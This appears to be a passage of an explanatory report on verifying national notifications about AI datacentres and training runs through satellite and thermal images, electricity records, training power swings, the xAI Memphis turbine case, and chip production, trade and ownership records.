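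Taking more pictures doesn't solve the problem, because if inference is heating the hall, it will probably heat it every night. Treating ten hot images from ten nights as independent would multiply the odds on a run by 1.06 ten times and raise its probability to about 63%, which overstates the evidence. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in science, makes the general point that observations with a shared cause provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Repeating an observation adds nothing if it is equally likely whether the claim is true or false.

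A power meter at the data centre could do much better. During training, the chips alternate about once a second between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter that takes readings at least twice a second to pick up this cycle. When the operator made no attempt to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs and raised a false alarm 1% of the time. A detection would therefore be about 96 times as likely if training were under way than if it were not, enough to raise a 50% probability of training to 99%. The method has not yet been tested on measurements from a real site, and other work with the same power cycle could also trigger it. The government that sent the notification would also have to allow a meter at the site.

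Every calculation of this kind needs starting odds, and two analysts may disagree about them. If one gave the hall a 20% chance of operating and the other gave it 80%, the hot image would raise the first estimate to 83% and the second to 99%. If they started with the same 20% and 80% for the training run, the image would barely change their estimates, and they would still disagree. The CIA's *Bayes Theorem for Analysis* describes a procedure in which analysts estimated only the likelihood ratio of each new item, while a computer stored the running odds. The analysts could then concentrate on weighing the latest evidence instead of reassessing the whole question each time.

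### Wording that evidence can contradict

"Entered service" is a poor choice of words in the invented message because it could mean that the grid connection is live, that engineers have switched on one rack, or that all 100,000 chips are working. "Operational" has the same weakness. The Federation of American Scientists calls "breaking ground" a subjective term, and found "steel structures" and "initial project phase" similarly unclear in a developer's announcements. If an image seems to contradict such a phrase, the sender can reply that the phrase meant something else.

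This vagueness weakens the evidence. Suppose the claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, and the thermal image then shows a cold hall. If "operational" can mean one working rack in a corner, a cold image might have a probability of 80% when the claim is true and 95% when it is false, so the chance that the claim is true falls only to 46%. If the sender has promised that nearly all the chips are running, the probability of a cold image when the claim is true drops to 5%, and the same image lowers the chance that the claim is true to 5%.

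Numbers can be vague too. The 100,000 chips would fill 12,500 servers of eight H100s each. The maker rates each server at 10.2 kW, but *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports a peak of only 8.4 kW during training. The servers would therefore need about 128 MW by the maker's rating and 105 MW by measurement. If cooling and other equipment added a quarter to the measured figure, the total would again be about 130 MW. A notification has to state which of these figures it means, or analysts who estimate 105 MW won't know whether they have caught an error.

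A better version of the message would be:

> On 14 February, the site at these coordinates had between 95,000 and 105,000 H100-equivalents installed and switched on, counted by peak 16-bit speed. It can draw up to 130 MW from the grid, including cooling, and drew more than 80 MW on average over the previous seven days. Between 1 and 4 March (UTC), its operator will start one training run on at least 90% of these chips. The run will last 95 to 105 days and use 3.0 to 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, including restarts. We will report within 48 hours if the run is cancelled, starts later or is interrupted for more than 72 hours.

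Evidence could now contradict each sentence. A cold hall on 10 February would be hard to reconcile with an average of 80 MW, and so would a substation too small to supply that much power. The text specifies 16-bit speed because chips work at different speeds depending on how precisely they store each number, so one site can have several totals in H100-equivalents. The sentence on FLOP is precise, but a satellite can't check it. An insider's account or figures the company publishes later could still contradict it.

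A sender may have honest reasons to resist this much detail. An exact chip count helps a rival estimate what the country can build, and a company's schedule can slip. The ranges and the four-day window allow for delays, much as the missile agreement allows a launch to happen some days late, but they have to stay narrow. If the sender could write that the run will start "in the first half of the year" on "a substantial share" of the chips, the notification would again fit almost any observation.

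## Checking construction with satellite images

The invented message gave map coordinates, 130 MW of capacity and 100,000 H100-equivalents. The recipient can order a photograph of the site from a commercial satellite company without asking the sender. A government may have sharper images from its own satellites, but researchers who use commercial images have published their methods and some of their errors.

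How much a satellite image can show depends first on its resolution, the length of ground that one pixel covers. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at a resolution of 10 metres, in which a 200-metre hall is 20 pixels long. That is enough to show a cleared field or a large new building. To tell a generator from a cooling unit, analysts need 50 centimetres or better, according to the 2026 study by the Federation of American Scientists, and the smallest fans are clear only at better than 30 centimetres. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Clouds can block the view at any of these resolutions, so analysts get fewer usable images of rainy regions.

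### What a data centre looks like from above

The main hall is one of the weaker clues because, like many warehouses, it is usually the largest building on the site and has a flat, pale roof. If the building has only trucks and loading bays around it, it is probably a warehouse. Epoch AI, a research group that compiles a database of large AI sites, looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together (*Methodology*).

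| Feature | Appearance from above | What can mislead an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Data hall | Largest building on the site, with a flat, pale roof | Warehouses and factories look similar |
| Substation | Grey lot with transformers, steel frames and metal bars | In China and the Gulf it may be inside a building; one nearby may serve a different site |
| Gas turbines for main power | Rows of large units with round exhaust stacks | Many sites have none, because their power comes from elsewhere |
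| Backup generators | Rows of narrow boxes beside the hall, without fans | They resemble storage containers |
| Air-cooled chillers | Long boxes with a grid of small fans, on the roof or beside the hall | The fans blur together in all but the sharpest images |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large, round fan openings | Other cooling units with large fans look similar |

A chiller is a refrigeration machine that removes heat from the hall. An air-cooled chiller stands outdoors and releases the heat with its own fans. A water-cooled chiller usually sits indoors and passes the heat to a cooling tower outside, which releases it into the air.

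Cooling towers are a good clue because small buildings rarely have them. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, according to government figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into about 2,000 square metres but must remove about 10 MW of heat, so its towers are unusual for a building that size. This clue doesn't work for smaller sites. A 1 MW site can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and a site with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre container. The 130 MW site in the invented message is much too large for this to be a problem.

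The Federation of American Scientists drew most of its descriptions of data centres from American sites and warns that designs vary between companies and countries. An analyst who has learned to recognise data centres in Ohio may therefore do worse in Inner Mongolia. The Federation also doubts that analysts could reliably identify an unfamiliar data centre without knowing where it was.

### From cleared land to a working site

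Builders first clear the site, mark out the hall and lay foundations. They put up the steel frame, then the roof and outer walls, and install the cooling equipment and substations near the end. In the final stage, commissioning, engineers test the equipment and bring it into service. Little of this final work is visible from above, and a few more cars in the car park are evidence only that people are at work.

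The order of construction steps can vary. At a Chinese data centre described in Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, one building had all its chillers before its roof was finished. Epoch compared it with earlier buildings on the same site and inferred that it would be operating by the end of 2026. Such comparisons are safer than applying one timeline to every site, because the time from construction to operation in Epoch's data ranges from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

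Analysts can see inside the hall only for a short time, before the roof goes on. Marks on the foundations may then show where the rows of racks will stand, which helps analysts estimate how many racks the hall can hold. A receiver who first looks at the site when the notification arrives has missed these marks, unless a satellite company happened to photograph the open foundations and kept the image.

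The Federation of American Scientists checked Khazna Data Centers' public claims about its site at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, against the stages of construction visible in eight satellite images from May 2024 to November 2025. Khazna, the largest builder of data centres in the Middle East and North Africa, planned 20 halls of 5 MW each at the site.

On 15 October 2024 Khazna announced that the project had broken ground. A free Sentinel-2 image from the previous day shows the outline of the site and a dark line across it. A sharper image from a month later shows that the line was the start of a road. The announcement was accurate and, if anything, late, since an image from May already shows two fenced construction yards.

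On 21 April 2025 the company said that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, with bare ground over much of the eastern side. Images from late May and June still show mainly foundations, so the builders had not finished the steel structures in the 18 days between the first image and the announcement. A metal framework was nearing completion only in August, when the eastern end was still exposed.

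"Steel structures" is one of the phrases the study found unclear, so Khazna may have meant something other than this framework. If it did mean the framework, the announcement came about four months too early. The study suggests that the company was optimistic or wanted to appear further along than it was.

Khazna also pushed back its opening date. In October 2024 it expected the site to be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it was promising the "initial project phase" for December 2026, which the study describes as much more realistic given the progress visible in the images. Analysts can use such a record to judge the next project. Epoch AI, for instance, mentions the Ajman delay next to its own forecast for the first buildings of Stargate UAE.

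Ajman was an easy case because the location was public and the builder did not hide the work. Khazna's claims were about construction, whereas the invented message also makes claims about power and chips.

### From fans to megawatts

Because a data centre's electricity ends up as heat, the size of its cooling equipment indicates how much power the site can use. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, says his group focuses on cooling because the group often has little other information about a site's power.

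The method in Epoch AI's documentation begins with a count of the cooling units. The analyst identifies their type, counts the fans on each and measures the fans' diameter and the area the unit covers. Epoch has compared these features with the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and the resulting statistical model estimates how much heat each unit can remove. Two formulas then turn heat into power:

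IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the maximum power for the computers and their network. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the power capacity of the whole facility divided by the power capacity of the computing equipment. Epoch normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

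The last step estimates the number of chips:

chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the other parts of each server, such as memory. The IT overhead, which Epoch sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model put their combined capacity at 210.5 MW of heat. A permit for the building gave the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which by the industry's usual conversion is about 212 MW.

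Few estimates are that good. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, because the same unit removes more or less heat depending on how the operator runs it, and an image does not show how fast the fans turn. Epoch says it has not seen errors that large in practice. Where it had another reference figure, such as one based on a known number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This range somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, since Epoch had used the reference figures to tune the model. A further analysis by Epoch suggests that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

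These ranges assume that the analyst has identified the equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch initially mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The mistake came to light because the model returned 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. An error that inflated the estimate by 50% might have gone unnoticed.

A study from the Federation of American Scientists describes how the method performed at Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch calculated a capacity of roughly 200 to 500 MW, while the published expected capacity was 300 MW. The range was wide enough to include a capacity two-thirds higher or a third lower than the published figure. The study's author had helped Epoch annotate its images, so this was not an independent test.

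A cruder comparison gave a closer estimate. The local utility had disclosed that one substation at Colossus would supply 150 MW. A third substation looked about the same size in the images, so the author inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. This matched the utility's announcement of a further 150 MW for the site. But the comparison worked only because the utility had published the first substation's capacity, and a foreign government might not allow its utilities to publish such figures.

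Epoch also combines different kinds of evidence. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. Some estimates were direct reports of power capacity and others came from the cooling and chip models, so their agreement is probably stronger evidence than six repetitions of one company announcement.

### The 130 MW claim

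Suppose that an image of the invented site shows four cooling towers like those in Omaha, which remove about 30 MW of heat each. If we assume a cooling overhead of 1.3 and use Epoch's peak PUE of 1.4, then

IT power = 4 × 30 MW ÷ 1.3 ≈ 92 MW

facility power = 92 MW × 1.4 ≈ 129 MW.

This matches the claim almost perfectly, but it would also match many other claims. With an error of up to a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the site's capacity could be anywhere from 92 to 181 MW, and there is a one-in-five chance that it is outside that range.

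The likelihood ratio shows which false claims the image could expose. Assume the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so that estimating double the true capacity is as likely as estimating half. An estimate of 129 MW is then about 30 times as likely if the site's capacity is 130 MW as if it is 65 MW, but only about 1.6 times as likely as if it is 100 MW. An analyst who began each comparison with even odds would be 97% sure that the sender had not doubled the figure, but only 62% sure that it had not raised 100 MW to 130 MW.

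The calculation assumes that the sender's 130 MW includes cooling. If the figure was the rated power of the servers alone, the site would need about 190 MW of cooling, or six or seven of these towers. Four towers would provide less than two-thirds of that.

The number of chips is harder to estimate. An H100 uses 700 watts, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with methods for checking compliance. Adding the chip's share of the server's other components brings that to 1,275 watts by the maker's rating, and Epoch's figure for IT overhead raises it to about 1,450. At that rate, 92 MW would support about 63,000 H100s, well short of the 100,000 H100-equivalents in the message.

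Newer chips do more computing for the same power. Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene site has 1,019,000 H100-equivalents on 824 MW of IT power, or about 810 watts each. At that rate, the invented site could hold about 114,000. The same four towers are therefore consistent with either 63,000 or 114,000 H100-equivalents, even if the cooling estimate is exact. Epoch also counts H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed, while the improved version of the message used 16-bit speed, so the two totals could differ for some chips.

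### Heim and Pilz's objection

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing resources behind AI, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they argued that the type of chip, the number of chips and the power consumption are all hard to determine from an image.

The federation concedes in its reply that satellite images cannot show chips or anything else indoors. It argues that the images are still valuable as an independent check on visible infrastructure and construction progress, and allow a broad estimate of capacity.

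Heim and Pilz are largely right about chips. When Epoch does not know which chips a site contains, it infers the type from estimates of what the owner had bought by the previous quarter. Those estimates come from company and trade records, and the image provides only the power figure. The inference would be much weaker for a Chinese company whose stock of chips is mixed or partly secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise recommends tracking chips, because undeclared data centres appear difficult to detect.

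Epoch's work answers part of the objection about power by showing that an image can give a rough figure for a site's capacity, the most power it could use. Heim and Pilz's point about consumption still holds, because the same equipment is visible whether the site is busy or idle.

The objection is also weaker against this check than against the task Heim and Pilz had in mind. To track the spread of computing power, researchers have to find the sites and add up what is in them. The receiver of a notification already has a location and a claimed figure, and only needs to see whether the site contradicts them. An image can show this conclusively if there is an empty field at the coordinates, or a hall without a roof where the sender has announced a working data centre.

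A finished data centre cannot run for long on more power than its cooling can remove as heat, so the cooling equipment sets an upper limit on its power. If a site had only four cooling towers, a claim of 500 MW would be very hard to believe, provided the analyst had found all the cooling. The analyst may miss some. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet Epoch AI says it can house tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch expects such designs to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

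Satellite images also don't show who is using the chips. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the terms for a particular site are often secret. A receiver could therefore confirm the building and its owner without knowing which company would train a model there.

Satellite images can set an upper limit on a site's power use, but not a lower one. Epoch AI puts average consumption at large AI data centres at 60–80% of capacity, which would be 78 to 104 MW for the invented site. But a finished hall whose chips have not arrived could be using almost no power.

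## Checking operation through power and heat

Nearly all of a data centre's electricity leaves as heat, because chips do no mechanical work and store almost no energy. An outsider can therefore check whether a finished hall is working by looking at the electricity going in or the heat coming out, and can use one to check the other. If a utility's records show 100 MW going into a site whose cooling towers are cold, either the records are wrong or the power is going somewhere else.

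A site's heat output matches its electricity use only if the electricity comes from outside. A gas turbine turns roughly a third of its fuel's energy into electricity and releases the rest through its exhaust, so a site that generates its own 130 MW this way gives off nearly 400 MW of heat.

### Heat seen from orbit

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and gives off more as it warms. Thermal satellites measure this radiation and convert it into a temperature. They work best at night, because a sunlit roof over an idle hall can be as hot as the roof of a busy one. They also work better in winter, when warm equipment stands out against cold ground.

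Free thermal satellite images are coarse. Each American Landsat satellite returns to the same place every 16 days and records temperature in pixels 100 metres wide, accurate to about 3 °C, according to *HeatMat* (2026), a study that simulates heat in cities. ECOSTRESS, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station, has a resolution of 70 metres, according to *Downscaling land surface temperature data using edge detection* (2026). A row of chillers that covered 2,000 square metres and was 15 °C warmer than its surroundings would fill a fifth of a Landsat pixel and raise the pixel's average by about 3 °C, no more than the instrument's error. A large hall fills several pixels and should be easier to see. A NASA-funded poster by Friedland (2025) shows the QTS data centre in Atlanta in Landsat thermal data from the first five months of 2022. Data spread over that many months may show that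 a site is warm, but an analyst cannot use them to work out which week it started up.

The British company SatVu sells much sharper thermal images, with a resolution of 3.5 metres. The same row of chillers would cover about 160 pixels. In December 2025 SatVu (2025) released an image of a data centre in Rockdale, Texas, in which only some of the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards are warm. The company says this shows which parts of the site were active. If so, a similar image could expose a sender who declared a whole campus operational when only one building was working.

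The Rockdale site mines bitcoin, so the image does not show what an AI data centre looks like. According to Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, SatVu did not identify the facility, which makes it harder for others to compare the image with the site's electricity use. The company described the activity as "near-real-time", but the image was probably about two years old. SatVu's first satellite failed in December 2023, and the second, HotSat-2, did not launch until 30 March 2026.

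SatVu says in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that it can detect a data centre starting up, often days or weeks before the public announcement. It also promises monitoring "regardless of weather", which cannot be true of the images themselves, because clouds block thermal infrared as well as visible light. According to DataCentreNews UK, SatVu has said that a future constellation could provide up to 20 passes a day. Until then, a few cloudy nights could hide the date a site started up.

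SatVu gives no error figures for its claims about load. The Federation of American Scientists left thermal imaging to future research, and there appears to be no independent published test that compares satellite temperatures with a data centre's metered power. There is also a physical reason to doubt that temperature alone could give a figure in megawatts. For equipment that cools with air,

heat removed = air flow × heat capacity of air × temperature rise.

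To remove 10 MW of heat, the fans have to move about 1,000 kilograms of air per second if the air warms by 10 °C, or 2,000 kilograms if it warms by 5 °C. The operator can choose either by changing the fan speed, and the equipment will look cooler at the higher speed even though it removes the same amount of heat. Heat output is even harder to estimate from images of cooling towers, because most of their heat leaves as water vapour. Thermal images are therefore much more useful for telling a working hall from an idle one than for telling 60 MW from 120 MW.

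### Electricity records

A company that wants a large supply of electricity must request it from a utility, often years ahead. The request shows how much the company hopes to use, and the substation the utility then builds limits how much it can take from the grid, but only meter readings show how much it actually uses.

The public records for xAI's Colossus site in Memphis contain all three kinds of figure. In May 2025 the local utility reported that the new substation, planned for 150 MW, was supplying 142 MW and an older one was supplying 8 MW. xAI had also requested another 150 MW. An analyst who counted that request as consumption would have estimated the site's grid power at twice the true figure.

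Meter readings over a whole day also help distinguish a data centre from a single-shift factory, because the data centre's demand stays fairly flat while the factory uses much less at night. The utility has these readings, but a foreign government would have to find them in published data or obtain them through intelligence. Comparing thermal images taken at different hours could be a rough substitute.

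Utility records don't include electricity that a company generates for itself. In spring 2025, Colossus had gas turbines with almost three times the capacity of its grid supply, and counting them required aerial photographs.

### The gas turbines in Memphis

xAI began installing the turbines soon after the project became public in June 2024. The Federation of American Scientists writes that xAI had permits for 15 temporary turbines that year, but local sources contradict this. According to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, the group, which represented opponents of the turbines, asked the Shelby County Health Department for any permits on 1 August 2024, and the department found none. The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024) also cited the department as saying that the turbines had no air permit. xAI applied for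 a permit for 15 permanent turbines in January 2025 and received it on 2 July. In spring 2025, then, the number of permitted turbines was zero.

xAI argued that the turbines were temporary and too small to require a permit, and the health department agreed, according to E&E News' *Enviros appeal permit for Musk’s xAI turbines*. Fortune (2025) reported that officials cited an exemption of up to 364 days, but a lawyer for the Southern Environmental Law Center replied that no such exemption existed for turbines and that the 364 days had passed anyway.

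The Southern Environmental Law Center arranged a flight over xAI's data centre with SouthWings, an organisation of volunteer pilots. A photograph dated 31 March 2025 shows 35 turbines. The law center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* puts their combined capacity at 422 MW, about the same as a public gas power station in nearby Brownsville.

Memphis mayor Paul Young then said xAI had told him it was operating only 15 of the turbines. The photographs could not confirm or refute this, because an idle turbine looks much like a running one. Later in April the Southern Environmental Law Center arranged a second flight with a thermal camera. Its *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger* reports that 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off significant heat.

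This was strong evidence against the mayor's figure. A turbine stays warm for a while after it stops, but the operator would have had to shut down 18 of the 33 shortly before the aircraft arrived for only 15 to have been running. xAI could also have started the other 18 in the few days between the mayor's statement and the flight. The images were weaker evidence of how much electricity the turbines were producing. Thirty-three turbines of average size would generate about 400 MW at full power, but they would also be hot at part load.

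On 17 June the Southern Environmental Law Center notified xAI that the civil rights organisation NAACP intended to sue. xAI replied that its temporary units complied with all applicable laws. Two weeks later, a satellite image still showed at least 24 turbines at the site, according to the law center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). Memphis Flyer reported that the health department considered the temporary turbines irrelevant to the application for 15 permanent ones. xAI later told the local television station WREG that it had decommissioned all the temporary turbines. An image from October shows 12 turbines, which is consistent with that statement.

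The legal question took longer. The county's air pollution board dismissed an appeal against the permit as moot in December 2025. According to the law center's timeline, the US Environmental Protection Agency said in January 2026 that even temporary turbines need permits.

A similar dispute followed at xAI's power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, which serves its second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2. Journalists flew a drone with a thermal camera at the plant, and Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* reports that more than a dozen of the 27 unpermitted turbines were running. Regulators approved 41 turbines in March 2026. In July, emails from a regulator showed that xAI had installed 59 unpermitted turbines for Colossus 2, according to *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc,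 2026). On 1 November, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reported that a judge had refused to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit over the Southaven turbines, which is continuing.

A rival government could not normally send an aircraft or a drone over such a site. A turbine on a truck trailer would be only about one pixel wide even in SatVu's satellite images. Its exhaust, at several hundred degrees, might still stand out, but chillers are only slightly warmer than the surrounding air. The Memphis result therefore does not show that a satellite could count the working chillers at a grid-powered data centre.

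### Power swings during training

Electricity use can also reveal something about the work the chips are doing, because chips that train one model together all pause at the same moments to exchange results. During a pause an H100's power falls by about 80% almost instantly, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing such swings. If 100,000 H100s at 700 watts each paused together, demand would fall by

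100,000 × 700 W × 0.8 = 56 MW.

The cycle length varies with the model and the hardware. The simulated meter described earlier looked for a cycle of about one second, but *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025) measured a cycle of about 20 seconds.

The utility could record these swings with a fast instrument at the site's substation. An ordinary billing meter would miss them because it averages power over 15 minutes, or 900 one-second cycles. A thermal satellite would also miss them because the cooling system's water and metal take much longer than a second to warm up or cool down.

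Instruments elsewhere on the grid might detect a data centre's power oscillations. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) cites studies in which these oscillations spread into the wider power system. But a swing of 56 MW is about 0.01% of the load on a grid that carries 500,000 MW, and the analyst would still have to work out which site caused it. The United States and China do not share a grid, so either government would need a sensor in the other country or access to measurements from that country's utilities.

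Operators have good reasons to suppress the swings, which can strain equipment and destabilise the grid. Some connection rules also limit how much a site's demand may oscillate. The backup batteries at most data centres help little, because they store only a few minutes of power and are not designed for constant charging and discharging, according to *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026). Larger, dedicated batteries can do more, but for the fastest swings *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) recommends supercapacitors, which store little energy but tolerate very frequent charging.

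Some smoothing equipment, such as EasyRider, fits into the server racks and spreads sudden changes in power over 30 seconds or more. If we treat EasyRider as a simple filter with a time constant of 30 seconds, a 56 MW swing that repeats smoothly every second shrinks to about 1/190 of its size, or 0.3 MW. Slower swings are harder to hide, since the same swing over a 20-second cycle shrinks only to about a tenth, or roughly 6 MW.

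Equipment that buffers power fluctuations need not be expensive. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI*, built a 10 kW prototype from $3,500 of parts that works without changes to the training software. At that price, the parts for 100 MW of computing would cost $35 million. If that computing used 100,000 chips at $25,000 each, the parts would cost 1.4% as much as the chips.

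Software can do the same job without storage by giving the chips extra work during the pauses, though this wastes electricity. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a program that does this by drawing up to 800 watts per chip, which users can switch on with a single setting. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) instead proposes delaying the start of some jobs by a few seconds so that their peaks and troughs in power use partly cancel out. This suits a site with several training jobs, but it would do little for one run that occupies nearly all the chips, since they all have to pause together.

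Because smoothing is ordinary engineering, a steady load is not a sign of concealment. Smoothing also makes a failure to find swings very weak evidence against a training run. Suppose swings remain detectable in only 20% of training runs, and other work produces a similar pattern 1% of the time. An analyst who starts at 50% should raise the probability of a training run to 95% after finding swings, but lower it only to 45% after finding none. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also describes it as difficult to identify what chips are doing from their power use if a capable state is trying to hide the activity.

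### Was the invented site in service?

The first version of the invented message said only that the data centre had "begun operating". To test this, analysts would compare a thermal image from before the announced start with several from afterwards. If the cooling towers and transformers were cold in January and warm on every clear night in mid-February, the claim would be much more believable. They might have few such nights. If a satellite passes on three nights in a week and clouds cover the site 60% of the time, the chance of getting no usable image is

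0.6³ ≈ 0.22,

or more if cloudy nights tend to follow one another.

The number of warm towers can contradict the improved version's claim of an average of more than 80 MW over seven days. Each of the site's four towers can remove about 30 MW of heat, enough for about 32 MW of facility power by the method used earlier. If only one tower was warm all week, an average of 80 MW is very unlikely, even if the estimate is off by a factor of 1.4. With two warm towers, the limit would be about 65 MW, or 90 MW with the same error, so the claim might be true. Four warm towers would fit an average of either 80 MW or 40 MW, because the operator can spread a small load across all of them. To confirm the average, the receiver would need the utility's records, which should show at least 80 × 168 = 13,440 megawatt-hours for the week.

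A site can use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat even if the message about it is false, because it may contain the wrong machines. Bitcoin mining uses specialised chips that cannot train an AI model, and ordinary cloud computing can run on processors that would add little to a count of H100-equivalents. Readings over several weeks may help to identify these uses, since some bitcoin miners switch off when electricity is expensive and cloud demand often falls at night. But AI data centres can also reduce their load on request, and a cloud company can fill quiet hours with other work. If the site is using the promised chips to answer users' requests, the claim that it is in service is true, whether or not the training run announced for March takes place.

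Before a data centre opens, engineers often test its power supply and cooling with load banks, which are large electric heaters that draw power and give off heat as the computers would. During these tests, a hall with no chips installed can draw tens of megawatts and warm every cooling tower. An analyst could mistake the tests for the start of operation, though they usually end within weeks.

A sender could also use the heaters to deceive. At $60 per megawatt-hour, 80 MW costs about $800,000 a week, or $42 million a year, while the chips would cost billions. The utility's records and the thermal images would then both match the notification, so the receiver would need separate evidence that the chips exist and reached the site.

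## Checking chip numbers through production, trade and ownership records

Power use alone can't confirm that a site holds 100,000 H100-equivalents, because heaters can draw as much power. Buying that many AI chips also creates commercial records, since the buyer has to order them from one of a few designers, pay billions of dollars and bring them across several borders. Analysts can add up these transactions to check whether a country or company could own as many chips as a notification claims.

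### From wafer to server

Nvidia and most other AI chip designers own no chip factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced chips for them. It prints circuits onto silicon discs called wafers, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and cuts each wafer into small rectangles called dies. Ordinary memory can't supply data fast enough for an AI die, so the die needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory dies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market for this memory. A packaging plant, usually also TSMC's, mounts the AI die and its memory stacks side by side on a shared base. The finished chips go to server assemblers, and from there to data centres.

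With so few producers, Koopmanschap and Barten argue, governments could follow every new chip from the factory to its destination. Outsiders have no such access, but they can still estimate output, because the scarcest component sets a limit:

maximum output = the smallest of (working dies, memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip, packaging capacity)

A standard wafer has room for about 60 H100 dies, and each H100 uses five memory stacks. If four in five dies work, 100,000 H100s take about 2,100 wafers and 500,000 stacks. The data behind Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) use this kind of conversion for leading chip designers. An output estimate must be wrong if it requires more memory than the three memory makers could supply.

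Revenue gives a more direct estimate. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia earned $102.3 billion from computing products for data centres in the year to January 2025, but it doesn't consistently break sales down by chip. That revenue would mean 4.1 million chips at an average price of $25,000, or 3.4 million at $30,000. Epoch therefore has to estimate prices and the mix of models, partly from what Nvidia tells investors.

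This works less well when a company designs chips for its own data centres, because there may be no sale to count. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. Epoch's *Changelog* (2026) for its sales data explains that the old figure relied on inferences from one large Amazon project, while the new one uses volumes that Amazon disclosed.

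### What is left over

Once analysts have an estimate of output, they subtract the chips whose owners they know. For a single country,

chips with no known owner = domestic output + imports − exports − known purchases.

Bloomberg journalists did a similar calculation for Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), they found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found servers equivalent to about 86,000. That leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for. Some may have gone to China, but the calculation can't show where they are, and Epoch says it is possible that none did.

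Worldwide, imports and exports cancel out. Using Epoch's ownership data, Koopmanschap and Barten reported 20.2 million chips and could trace 15.7 million of them to named companies. They attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

Those figures are probably H100-equivalents, not individual chips. In April 2026 Epoch found that it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's Nvidia hardware from the "Other" category. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data puts the mistake at about one million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Koopmanschap and Barten may have used the data from before this correction, in which case the 3.36 million should be closer to 2.4 million.

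A 5% mistake in the total therefore became a mistake of roughly a quarter in "Other". Subtraction often magnifies percentage errors in this way. If the 20.2 million and the 15.7 million could each be wrong by 5%, independently of each other, the difference of 4.5 million could be wrong by about 1.3 million, or 28%. The real error may be smaller, since Epoch estimates many owners' holdings as shares of the total, so some errors cancel.

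Later that month Epoch added smuggled Nvidia chips to the data. The 1.12 million for China seems to exclude them, because it is close to Epoch's figure for legal imports and domestic production alone. Epoch's central estimate is that smugglers had brought another 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. If these were previously counted under "Other", moving them raises China's holdings to about 1.8 million and lowers "Other" to 2.7 million, or to 1.7 million if the Oracle mistake was still in the data.

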